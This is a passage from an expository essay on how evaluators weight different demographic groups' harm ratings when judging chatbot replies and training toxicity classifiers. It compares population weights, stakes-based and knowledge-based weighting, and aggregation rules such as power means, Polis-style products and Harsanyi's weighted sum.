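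They tested this in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets, using 12 yes-or-no ratings of each for offensive language and hate speech. Half of their imaginary population is lenient and half is strict. If a share p of the original raters called a tweet offensive, a lenient person does so with probability p − β and a strict person with probability p + β, within the limits of 0 and 1. The researchers varied β from 0.05 to 0.30 and simulated four datasets for each value:

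| Dataset | Lenient ratings per tweet | Strict ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

The adjusted dataset starts from the smaller unbalanced one. Strict people supply a third of its ratings but make up half the population, so their weight is 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5. The weight for lenient people is 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 2 and 1.

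The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of the original raters who objected. For offensive language, the gap grew with β for both unbalanced datasets. With the adjusted dataset, it stayed close to the gap for the representative dataset.

F1 scores, which depend only on yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between datasets. The arithmetic suggests why. In the smaller unbalanced dataset, the expected share of objections is

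(6(p − β) + 3(p + β)) / 9 = p − β/3

Even at the largest β, the estimated share of people who find a tweet offensive is only 10 percentage points too low, so the majority verdict changes only for tweets that 50% to 60% of people find offensive.

For hate speech, the adjustment didn't improve calibration on the full set of tweets. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation. Lenient people can't object less than 0% of the time, so when p is near zero, even the representative dataset has more objections than it should, given the original ratings. On tweets that 40% to 60% of raters had marked, the adjustment did help for both kinds of language.

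These results show that copying can work when the evaluator knows exactly which trait divides the raters, but real raters may differ for reasons that no one has recorded. Copies also add no new opinions, so by Kish's formula the 12 ratings per tweet in the adjusted dataset are equivalent to only 8 independent ones.

Rounding the weights can also distort the groups' shares. In the running example, the weights of 0.86, 1.25 and 1.50 round to 1, 1 and 2, which would reduce B's share of the data from 20% to 18% when it should rise to 25%. A larger constant makes the rounding more accurate but the dataset bigger. Eckman and colleagues note that developers could instead apply the weights directly during training.

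### HUMAINE: ranking language models with census weights

Population weights can also be used to estimate which of several language models people prefer overall. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduces a ranking called HUMAINE, based on the preferences of 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants.

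Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed language models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and for each of four qualities, such as communication style. The study compared 28 language models and collected 119,890 judgements. The researchers recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics.

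Their statistical method, a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, extends the comparison formula that reward models use. It allows for ties and takes account of who made each comparison. When a participant compares models i and j, the advantage of i is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j) / √3

Here θ is a language model's general score. The term u adds up three adjustments, one each for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities are

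P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where ν controls how common ties are, and Z is the sum of the three numerators. "Hierarchical" means that the adjustments use partial pooling.

Suppose i's general score is 0.2 higher than j's, i's adjustment is +0.3 for young people and −0.3 for older people, and all other adjustments are zero. Then η is 0.37 for a young participant and 0.03 for an older one. If ν is 0.22, i wins 61% of comparisons by young people and 46% of those by older people.

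To get a score for the population, the researchers average the adjustments with population weights:

θ_i + (Σ w_a u_ia + Σ w_e u_ie + Σ w_p u_ip) / √3

The three sums run over age groups, ethnic groups and political groups. As in raking, only the totals for each attribute are needed. The researchers describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

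Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 language models, according to the statistical model. Age divided participants most. A language model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

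Some of this movement is probably noise, because many of the lower-ranked language models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were of similar size, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other attributes. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* also reports that ratings of both offensiveness and politeness differed most by age. An evaluator weighting such ratings should check the age mix of the raters first.

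Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom reveal differences in safety. Population weights can't correct for this, and a study of harm needs conversations in which harmful replies are likely.

The formula also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. The researchers checked this for the frequency of ties, but not for which language model won. Combinations of age and politics explained 7% of the variation between groups in the United States and 35% in the United Kingdom. Combinations of politics and ethnicity explained 50% in the United Kingdom, but some of those groups were tiny, such as Black supporters of the party Reform UK, with only 26 observations. Where combinations matter, weighting each attribute separately can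 misjudge what the population prefers.

### Which population counts

Population weights can seem neutral, since the numbers come from a statistics office instead of the evaluator. But someone must first decide which population to match. In the running example, three choices might give:

| Population | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the country | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.07 |
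| Users of the chatbot | 75% | 17% | 8% | 0.92 |
| People whom such replies describe | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.43 |

Each person in a row's population has equal weight, but the reply is harmful by the first and third standards and acceptable by the second.

Weights that match the users suit a company that wants to please its customers. But if offensive replies drive members of C away, their share of the users falls, and so does their influence over what counts as offensive. Matching the people affected avoids this, but there is no census of them, so the evaluator has to estimate who they are. For a chatbot available worldwide, one could argue for matching the world's population. Weighting the raters in DICES-990 by their countries' populations would give India about four fifths of the total weight and the United States about one fifth.

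The available data may instead determine which population to match. Petrova and colleagues limited HUMAINE to two countries partly because they needed census data for the weights. *KorNAT* covers adult citizens, which leaves out children and foreign residents, who may also use chatbots. The evaluator must also decide which attributes to match. For example, weights for age and ethnicity don't ensure the right share of religious people. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, religious people's toxicity ratings differed more from other people's than ethnic minorities' ratings did.

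Even with the right population, a small group can lose on the outputs that harm it most. Suppose A and B both give a reply an average rating of 0.5. With 15% of the weight, C would have to give it at least

(1 − 0.85 × 0.5) / 0.15 ≈ 3.8

out of 4 for the combined rating to reach 1. If C's average were 3, the reply would pass as harmless. Accurate population weights correct for C's shortage of raters, but they don't take account of how much more a reply may hurt C than anyone else.

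Defenders of population weights can reply that equal weight per person is the most widely accepted default. Elections work this way, and it doesn't require the evaluator to judge whose opinion is better. It also prevents the evaluator from changing the result by splitting a group into smaller ones, as with A's five age bands. (Equal group weights predicted national survey answers slightly better in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but only because of errors in the predictions or the population shares.)

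The comparison with elections is limited because most democracies also have courts and constitutional rights to protect minorities from the majority, and a weighted mean has no such protection. Still, population shares give other people a reference point. If an evaluator gives C 30% of the weight, anyone can see that this is twice its share of the population and ask why.

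## Giving some groups more weight than their numbers

With population weights, each member of group C counts exactly as much as each member of A. An evaluator who wants C to count for more might give the three groups equal weights, or give C half the weight and divide the rest between A and B by population:

| Weights | A | B | C | Combined rating | Members of A with the influence of one member of C |
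|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60% | 25% | 15% | 1.07 | 1 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.37 | 4 |
| Half to C | 35% | 15% | 50% | 1.45 | 5.7 |

This reply counts as harmful under all three sets of weights, but for other replies the result can depend on the weights. A reply that A and B rated 0.5 and C rated 3 would count as harmless with population weights, but it would score 1.33 with equal weights and 1.75 with half the weight on C.

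The reasons for giving a group extra weight are partly moral (who has a right to a say) and partly epistemic (who knows most about the harm). Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) rely on both in *When the Majority is Wrong* when they argue that members of a group are well placed to judge text that may demean it. Those members are the most affected and probably have the most relevant experience. But the two kinds of reason need different evidence and can support giving extra weight to different people.

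### People with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey write in *Democracy and Proportionality* that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". By stakes they mean how much the decision affects a person's interests, in the broad sense of how well his or her life goes. Strong feelings about an issue aren't enough, and neither is a purely financial interest, since otherwise the company selling a chatbot might claim the largest share of power. On this view, one vote each is right for general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes disrespect the people who must live with a decision made by others whom it barely affects.

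Another argument for Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle is based on its results. Suppose a chatbot could stop making a certain kind of joke. If it did, 85 people would each lose 1 unit of well-being and 15 people would each gain 10. If everyone has one vote, the chatbot keeps the jokes by 85 votes to 15. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's gain or loss, the chatbot drops them by 150 to 85. As long as people vote for their own interests, this weighting always picks the option with the larger total benefit, because the two vote totals equal the total gains and the total losses.

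By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who gives C half the total weight assumes that people in C, who make up 15% of the population, each have stakes 85/15 ≈ 5.7 times as large as everyone else's. The evaluator would need some evidence for that figure.

Ratings also differ from votes in that a rating from 0 to 4 might record how much someone cares. If a member of C rates a reply 4 because it hurts her badly, giving her extra weight for being hurt counts that hurt twice. The risk of double counting is smaller if the raters were asked how harmful the reply is to people in general, so the evaluator should check what question they answered before weighting them by stakes.

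*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends a similar principle because people should control their own lives as far as possible. It gives the example of three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and hardly at all to the other two. All three proposals can fail by two to one if the votes count equally, whereas weighting votes by stakes gives each person the result that matters most to them.

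Some philosophers object that unequal votes make people unequal. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Niko Kolodny's version: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." The article replies that weights based on different stakes need not make people unequal. This reply is more convincing for a rule that gives every group more weight on text about itself than for one that gives group C half the weight on every subject, because only the first rule treats all groups alike.

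Even the first kind of rule can give some groups more influence overall. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) uses hate-speech data in which 47% of the ratings concern posts about Black people and 15% concern posts about Asian people. Black raters would therefore get extra weight about three times as often as Asian raters. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca hold that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply that equal totals are fair only if people are equally affected overall. A group that faces more attacks has more at stake in what a filter lets through.

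However, the principle doesn't always favour the group that a text describes. Wrongly removing a comment also affects the person who wrote it. Whether C should get more weight depends on whose interests the decision affects and by how much.

### When members of a group know more

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers have developed since the 1970s, holds that people's social position affects what they are able to know. People in a disadvantaged position may notice things that others can safely ignore. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Sina Fazelpour and Maria De-Arteaga that applies this idea to rating. On this view, a rater's expertise depends on how they are related to the content, so the same person may be an expert on one text and not on another.

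Studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite suggest that background knowledge changes ratings. Raters were less likely to call a text in African-American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. Experts who knew the local language made better-informed judgements of gang-related tweets than raters without that background. In another study, inexperienced raters used the label "hate speech" more often than experienced ones. Giving more weight to people who know more could therefore make a filter more lenient.

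Critics of standpoint theory object that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee special insight, and that the theory treats members of a group as if they all thought alike. Many standpoint theorists accept the first point. They think people develop a standpoint by reflecting on their experience, often together, and that outsiders can learn from it. A demographic survey records only a rater's social position, so it can't show who has developed a standpoint.

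Demographics may still be a useful shortcut if members of C are better informed on average. Evaluators can test this, for example by asking raters to explain coded insults and comparing their answers. If a historian from outside C did best, the epistemic argument would justify giving her extra weight, but the argument from stakes would not. The argument from stakes would still justify extra weight for a member of C who missed every coded insult, because that person has a stake in the result.

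The epistemic argument also resembles John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated people several votes because he thought they would judge political questions better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call his scheme unacceptable, even though they support giving more voting power to people with more at stake. Defenders of extra weight for C can answer that they credit C with expertise on only one subject, the harm that certain texts do to C, whereas Mill's educated voters would have had extra power over every issue.

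If some people do judge harm more accurately, statistics gives a rule for the weights. Suppose each group's rating is an independent estimate of the same true level of harm, without systematic error. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. If C's typical error is half as large as A's and B's, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, and the combined rating is

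(0.7 + 1.4 + 4 × 2.0) / 6 = 1.68

The formula doesn't use the groups' sizes, but it assumes that the reply has one true level of harm and that the groups disagree only because some are wrong. If the reply hurts people in C and leaves people in A unharmed, both groups may be reporting their own reactions correctly. Knowing more then helps to answer a narrower question, such as how much the reply hurts people in C, but it doesn't settle how much that hurt should count against other people's interests.

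### Correcting past exclusion

A group can still be affected by earlier decisions in which it had no say. If a developer's policies, example ratings and older models all came from a time when A supplied nearly every rater, giving C its population share from now on doesn't undo the effects of those decisions. On this argument, C should have more than its share until those effects are gone.

One objection is that the extra weight may give influence to people who weren't excluded and take it from people who excluded nobody. The argument also provides no way to determine how much extra weight is enough or when it should end. A shortage of raters from C is a reason to raise C's weight only as far as its population share.

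Defenders can answer by citing present disadvantage instead of history. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow the voting weights to favour people who are worse off. They first apply a function that grows more slowly at higher levels, such as a square root, to each person's well-being, and then calculate the difference a decision makes. Suppose a decision would raise one person's well-being from 1 to 4 and another's from 16 to 25. Each gets a voting weight of 1, since √4 − √1 = 1 and √25 − √16 = 1, although the second person would gain three times as much.

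Angell and Huseby reject weights that depend on how well off people are. They think a vote's weight should depend only on how much the decision affects the voter, however important social justice is. But they accept that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it, so in practice their weights would often favour disadvantaged people too. Neither approach depends on history, so a disadvantaged group would get extra weight even with no record of exclusion, and a group that suffered in the past but is now well off would not.

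### Counting groups equally, like states

Vermont has about 650,000 people and California more than 40 million, but each elects two US senators. *Power Inversion Democracy* uses this example to show how equal seats dilute the votes of people in large states. A Vermonter has about 62 times as much representation in the Senate as a Californian. By comparison, equal group weights give a member of group C four times the influence of a member of group A.

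The best argument for equal weights is that each group has its own point of view, which deserves a hearing however many people share it. Ten million people who agree still offer only one perspective. Equal weights also prevent the largest group from deciding nearly every case. This argument doesn't depend on small groups being wiser or having more at stake.

That independence is also a weakness. Members of A lose influence only because there are many of them, regardless of what they know or how much the decision affects them. States also have fixed borders and their own governments, whereas the evaluator defines the demographic groups and can change the result by redefining them.

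A possible compromise is to make each group's weight proportional to the square root of its size. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) found that weighting groups' delegates this way gives every individual equal influence if people's preferences are independent of one another and of their group. In a simple yes-or-no vote, for example, someone in a group four times as large is about half as likely to cast the deciding vote within that group, so giving the group's delegate twice the weight makes up the difference. In the running example, the weights would be 47%, 30% and 23%, and the combined rating would be 1.21.

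However, Kurz and colleagues also found that weights should move quickly towards population shares when opinion divides along group lines. Group weights matter only when groups disagree, so their result is weak support for departing from population weights here. Their result also concerns delegates who vote for whole groups, whereas every individual rating moves a weighted mean a little, and only population weights give each person the same influence.

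### What content moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for a fictional social media platform. Each moderator saw one of five sets of sample comments and then filled twelve seats by choosing the jurors' gender, race and politics. Two moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", so the researchers analysed the remaining 16 juries.

Non-White jurors held about three quarters of the seats on these juries, 2.9 times their share of the dataset. The share of nonbinary jurors was 31.5 times as high as in the dataset. This multiple is so large mainly because only about 1% of the original raters were nonbinary. The shares of liberals and conservatives didn't change significantly.

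The moderators' explanations include versions of all the arguments above. The counts come from answers to open questions, which one researcher sorted into themes:

| Explanation | Moderators |
|---|---|
| Diversity, equal representation or fairness | 13 |
| Priority for groups that the sample comments targeted | 10 |
| Relevant experience or knowledge | 7 |
| Marginalisation or historical harm | 6 |
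| Expected to find toxic what other groups would find toxic | 3 |

The last explanation differs from the others because the evaluator chooses jurors for the verdicts they are likely to give. An evaluator who does this has already decided which comments are toxic, so the jury only confirms that decision.

Gordon and colleagues then compared the juries' predicted verdicts with those of a standard classifier. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts changed. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. But the juries and the standard classifier used different models, and the jury model predicts individuals much better, so some verdicts might have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's mix of raters. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, one would have to run the jury model with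 both their mix of jurors and the dataset's.

The study is weak evidence of what people in general would choose. The researchers recruited the moderators through a chat server for moderators and by contacting people individually. All of them were under 35. Twelve were White, two were Asian, three were multiracial and one didn't say. The moderators had also just read an explanation of how a majority-vote algorithm differs from a jury, which may have suggested departing from the majority.

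The form may also have influenced the results. It offered seven options for race, six of them non-White. Someone who spread the jury seats evenly across the options would have given 86% of the seats to non-White jurors, and the average jury included 5.7 of the seven options. A form with only "White" and "non-White" might have produced very different juries.

### Juries that depend on the topic

A jury that suits comments about women may not suit comments about religion. Gordon and colleagues therefore also describe conditional juries, whose members change with the text. In their example, six of the twelve seats stay the same. If a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo, the other six go to women, and if it contains #blm, they go to Black jurors. The evaluator could also assign seats using software that sorts texts by topic.

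Suppose the evaluator in the running example reserves six seats for C whenever a reply is about C, and fills the other six according to population shares. C then has 57.5% of the weight on those replies, and the combined rating is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.07 ≈ 1.54. On replies about other subjects, C's weight returns to 15%. This rule fits the argument from stakes better than a fixed bonus does. It also fits the epistemic argument, since C's members have no obvious expertise on unrelated subjects.

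Hashtags are a crude way to find the people affected, though, because supporters and opponents of a movement use the same ones and many insults have no hashtag. Someone also has to decide which group each topic belongs to. Fleisig and colleagues point out that evaluators may not recognise whom a text targets and may let their own views influence which jurors they pick.

### Predicting whom a comment targets

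To avoid relying on the evaluator for this, Fleisig and colleagues trained two models. The first predicts how a particular person would rate a comment. Its input is a short description of the person, covering demographics and opinions about online content, followed by the comment. The researchers trained it on the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues had used for jury learning.

The second model takes the comment and generates a list of groups the comment may harm. It was trained on Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts that people had labelled with the groups each post targeted. The system then searches for raters whose descriptions match a listed group and predicts their ratings.

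Information about the raters made these predictions more accurate. For the average rating by members of the target group, the error was 0.59 on the 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the comment. For comments those members found at least slightly offensive on average, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.80. An error of 0.80 is still large on a scale where 0 means "not at all toxic" and 1 means "slightly toxic".

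Identifying the groups a comment targeted was also difficult. The researchers labelled 100 comments by hand and found that the model's list of groups was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. The groups it missed were most often defined by race (33%) or religion (23%).

The error of 0.59 doesn't include these mistakes, because the researchers measured it on raters from whichever group the model had named. If the model labels a comment about Asian people as being about Hispanic people, it can still get a good score by accurately predicting Hispanic raters' answers. The data also don't record each rater's religion, only how important religion is to them, so no model could pick out Muslim raters to judge a comment about Muslims.

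The effect of such errors depends on how an evaluator uses the predictions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest comparing the target group's predicted rating with the majority's and sending a comment to human moderators when the two disagree. A wrong prediction then takes up some of a moderator's time. If the system automatically gave the predicted target group half the weight, the same mistake could determine the verdict.

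### Giving the targeted group all the weight

Gupta and colleagues developed a model in which the evaluator can set a separate weight for every pairing of a rater group with a target group. They call it SAJ-MTL, for "Stakeholder-Aware Joint Multi-Task Learning". For a text x that targets group t, the combined prediction is

P(toxic) = Σ π(a, t) f(x, a, t), summed over the rater groups a

Here f(x, a, t) is the predicted probability that a member of group a would call the text toxic, and π(a, t) is the weight of group a's judgement on texts about group t. For each target group t, the weights sum to one. The evaluator can change them without retraining the model.

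Some pairings of rater group and target group are rare, which makes them hard to learn. Only 1.2% of the ratings in the main dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, are by Asian raters of posts about Asian people, while 37% are by White raters of posts about Black people. The model therefore learns one component for each rater group and one for each target group, then adds them. Ten rater groups and ten target groups need 20 components, instead of 100 for every pairing. Asian raters' judgements of other posts can then improve the model's predictions for posts about Asian people.

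In their tests, Gupta and colleagues gave the targeted group a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. For the reply in the running example, the combined rating would be C's rating of 2.0. These weights go much further than the arguments from stakes or knowledge require, since other people usually have some stake in a decision and some understanding of it. The rule also applies to every group, so only White raters judge posts about White people, which the argument from past exclusion wouldn't support.

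The table compares the model with two alternatives on posts about four racial groups. One alternative adds the rater's group to the text as extra words, and the other accounts only for the group a post targets. Recall is measured against the targeted group's own ratings.

| Model | F1 with known targets | F1 with predicted targets | Gap between highest and lowest recall, known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
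| SAJ-MTL | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Rater's group added to the text | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Target only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

With known targets, SAJ-MTL found 70% of the toxic cases for Black people but only 53% for Asian people, so it missed nearly half of what Asian raters themselves had called toxic. The test set had only about 124 ratings by Asian raters of posts about Asian people, because the dataset has 621 and a fifth of the posts went into the test set.

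These scores measure how well each model predicts the ratings of the group the researchers chose to prioritise. They can't show that the choice was right, because a model that gave weight to other groups would lose points whenever those groups disagreed with the prioritised one.

### When a group is divided about itself

Even members of the targeted group may disagree about a text. For example, about seven of the 23 Black raters did not call the chatbot's reply about a "lynching tree" unsafe. They may also disagree about whether a slur is acceptable when a member of the group uses it, or whether a joke about the group is affectionate or insulting.

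Giving a group extra weight makes a split within it more important but doesn't resolve it. Suppose half of C rates a reply 0 and half rates it 4. Their mean is 2.0, as in the running example, but no member of C rates it 2. With only ten raters, the split raises the standard error of C's mean from 0.41 to 2 / √10 ≈ 0.63. If C has half the weight, it contributes half of that, about 0.32, to the uncertainty of the combined rating.

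Disagreement within C has different implications under the moral and epistemic arguments. If C has extra weight because the reply affects its members, they still have a claim to that weight when they disagree. But the evaluator should ask whether the reply affects some of them more than others. A reply that mocks older women in C may hardly affect the young men, and under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle the women would then get more of C's weight.

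If C has extra weight because its members know more, disagreement among them weakens the case for that weight. When they disagree about a fact, such as whether a phrase is a coded insult, some of them must be wrong. The evaluator then needs another sign of who is better informed, such as experience moderating that kind of content. If they agree on the facts but disagree about what is acceptable, factual knowledge can't settle the disagreement.

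Both teams tried to preserve such disagreement. Gupta and colleagues trained one version of their model on a single merged rating per group and another on every individual rating. Keeping the individual ratings raised F1 only from 0.64 to 0.65 when averaged over groups, and from 0.61 to 0.64 over all predictions. Fleisig and colleagues predicted how much the target group's ratings of a comment would vary. Their average error for the variance was 1.22, compared with 1.69 for the model given only the comment. Ratings with a standard deviation of 1.3 have a variance of about 1.7, so an error of 1.22 is large enough to make a divided group look fairly united.

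Fleisig and colleagues recommend particular care with comments on which the target group seems divided. They suggest asking more members of the group to rate these comments or leaving the decision to people from that community. More raters would show how large the split is and whether it follows age, gender or some other difference within the group. If opinion remains evenly divided, giving the group a larger weight will not produce a verdict that most of its members support.

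## Choosing the rule that combines the groups

With population weights, the reply in the running example has a mean rating of 1.07, so it counts as harmful. But the share of the population who would rate it 1 or more is

0.60 × 35% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.15 × 80% = 21% + 15% + 12% = 48%

If people voted on whether the reply is harmful, they would narrowly decide that it isn't. The two calculations use the same groups, ratings and weights, and differ only in the combination rule.

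The table lists some other rules. Here m_g is group g's mean rating, q_g is the share of the group that objects (rates the reply 1 or more), and a_g = 1 − q_g is the share that accepts it. The symbol Π means the product of the values for all the groups.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Σ w_g m_g | 1.07 | Harmful (at least 1) |
| Majority vote | Σ w_g q_g | 48% object | Not harmful (under half) |
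| Worst-off group | Largest m_g | 2.0 | Harmful (at least 1) |
| Power mean with p = 0 | Π a_g^(w_g) | 48% acceptance | Harmful (under half) |
| Product, as used by Polis | Π a_g | 0.052 | None, as it only ranks replies |

### Counting objections or measuring their strength

A weighted mean takes account of how strongly people object, whereas a vote counts a rating of 4 the same as a rating of 1. If raters use only whole numbers, 52% of the population give the reply a 0 and the other 48% give it an average of 1.07 / 0.48 ≈ 2.2, which lifts the overall mean above 1.

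The mean therefore helps a minority whose members object strongly, but it also lets raters gain by exaggerating. A rater who wants the reply removed but would honestly rate it 2 can double her effect on the mean by answering 4, whereas exaggerating would gain her nothing in a vote. Paid raters have little reason to exaggerate, but people might if they know their ratings will set a platform's rules.

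The evaluator could also let each group cast all its weight for its own majority's verdict, as most American states do in presidential elections. Most of A accepts the reply, so the reply passes by 60% to 40%. This rule ignores the 35% of A who object. With equal group weights, B and C would outvote A and the reply would count as harmful.

Under any of these rules, a small group can still lose on the replies that harm it most, even if all its members rate them 4.

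### Going by the worst-off group

To protect such a group, the evaluator can judge each reply by the rating of the group that finds it most harmful. Group weights then have no effect, so C's rating of 2.0 decides the verdict whether C makes up 15% of the population or 1%. Developers can also use this rule to train a language model.

Some organisations already use this rule to look for common ground. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes Remesh, an online discussion platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh scores each statement by its approval rate in the group that approves of it least, and the organisers usually define the groups in advance. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that kept statements if agreement in every demographic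 group was above a threshold. The project also selected statements with the algorithm behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, to reduce the risks of relying on the lowest score when there are many groups.

Sampling error creates one such risk. Suppose ten groups all have a true mean of 0.7, and the evaluator measures each with a standard error of 0.41, as for C's ten raters. The highest of the ten measured means will average about 1.3, so the reply will usually count as harmful even though no group's true mean is above 1. Adding more groups makes such false alarms more common.

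The rule also gives every group a veto, whatever its reasons. A group that objected to any mention of same-sex couples could block harmless replies about them as easily as gay people could block insults.

### Power means between the two

Power means allow a compromise between the weighted mean and the worst-off group. Applied to acceptance rates, the formula is

M_p = (Σ w_g a_g^p)^(1/p)

where the evaluator chooses p. At p = 1 it gives the weighted mean. As p falls, groups with low acceptance count for more, until only the lowest acceptance rate matters. (The formula doesn't work at p = 0, where the power mean is instead the product in the table above.) The acceptance rates in the running example are 65%, 40% and 20%, so the results with population weights are:

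| p | Combined acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 (weighted mean) | 52% |
| 0 | 48% |
| −1 | 44% |
| −5 | 29% |
| −∞ (lowest group) | 20% |

If a reply needs 50% to pass, this one passes at p = 1 and fails at p = 0.

The effect of p resembles an extra weight for dissatisfied groups. If one more member of C accepts the reply, the score rises by

(a_A / a_C)^(1 − p)

times as much as if one more member of A does. That ratio is 1 at p = 1, about 3.3 at p = 0 and about 10.6 at p = −1. Unlike a fixed group weight, it changes from reply to reply, and it would favour A on a reply that A disliked most.

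Blair and colleagues prove that, for two groups, power means with p no higher than 1 are the only rules that meet three conditions. The rule must add up a function of each group's approval, weighted by group size. Multiplying both approval rates by the same number must multiply the score by that number. And for a given total number of supporters, the score must be highest when the groups approve at equal rates. The proof doesn't determine p, which depends on how much overall acceptance the evaluator would give up to help the least satisfied group.

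### Multiplying acceptance rates, as Polis does

Polis is another discussion platform, best known for informing Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing. Participants vote on one another's statements, and software groups people who tend to vote alike. Polis scores each statement by multiplying the groups' approval rates. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the aim is to let even one small, united group prevent a statement from scoring highly.

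The project also adds 1 to each group's number of agreements and 2 to its number of votes before dividing, so a few votes can't produce extreme estimates. If two of C's ten raters accept the reply, C's rate becomes 3/12 = 25% instead of 20%. If none accept it, the rate becomes 1/12 instead of 0, so C's opposition greatly lowers the score without making it zero.

Without that adjustment, the product for the running example is 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.052. This score has no natural cut-off, but it can be compared with another reply's score. If half of every group accepts a second reply, that reply scores higher, at 0.5³ = 0.125, although slightly fewer people accept it overall (50% compared with 52%).

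The product has no group weights, so it ranks replies in the same order as a power mean with p = 0 and equal group weights. The evaluator can therefore again change the outcome by splitting a group. If A becomes five age bands with identical opinions, the original reply scores 0.65⁵ × 0.40 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0093 and the second scores 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.0078, so the original reply now wins even though no one's opinion has changed. The Computational Democracy Project warns that its scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

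Blair and colleagues point out that multiplying the groups' approval rates without accounting for group size can favor the smaller group. Suppose a population of 100 is split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people approve of a statement. The lower of the two approval rates is highest when 60% of each group approves, which gives a product of 0.36. But the product is highest, at 0.43, when 30 people from each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one.

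The two rules may still agree on most real statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that, with two opinion groups, the lower approval rate closely tracked the product.

Blair and colleagues object that both platforms rely on one fixed set of groups, which may miss important divisions. They propose using each statement in turn to divide people into those who approve of it and those who don't, then averaging the scores over all these divisions. One version amounts to adding up how often each pair of a statement's supporters disagree about other statements. With this method, the evaluator doesn't have to choose demographic groups, but can't choose weights for them either.

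### What Harsanyi's theorem supports

The best-known argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are for that person. He also assumed that whoever decides for everyone ranks prospects by expected utility and is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. He proved that the decision-maker must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

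The worst-off rule can conflict with these assumptions. In a simple case, half of chatbot X's replies harm group A at a level of 3 and don't harm group C, and the other half harm C at 3 and don't harm A. Every reply by chatbot Y harms both groups at 1.6. Both groups expect less harm from X, which averages 1.5 for each. But an evaluator who judges each reply by its worst-off group scores X at 3 every time and Y at 1.6, and so chooses Y. A weighted mean with positive weights always favors a chatbot that both groups expect to be less harmful.

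The evaluator could avoid the problem by averaging each group's ratings over all replies before looking for the worst-off group. But then nobody could judge a single reply without knowing what else the chatbot writes.

The theorem does not determine the weights. It also applies to utilities, and a harm rating from 0 to 4 may not measure utility, since moving from 3 to 4 may be far worse for someone than moving from 0 to 1. Finally, the theorem does not show how to compare one person's utility with another's. Doubling the numbers on one person's scale and halving that person's weight gives the same total, so even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how the scales compare.

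Some economists reject the assumption that the decision-maker should follow expected utility. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum can rank giving a benefit outright to one of two people no lower than tossing a coin for it, although the coin toss gives both a chance. A weighted mean likewise doesn't account for the unfairness of the same group always bearing the harm.

### Juries and the luck of the draw

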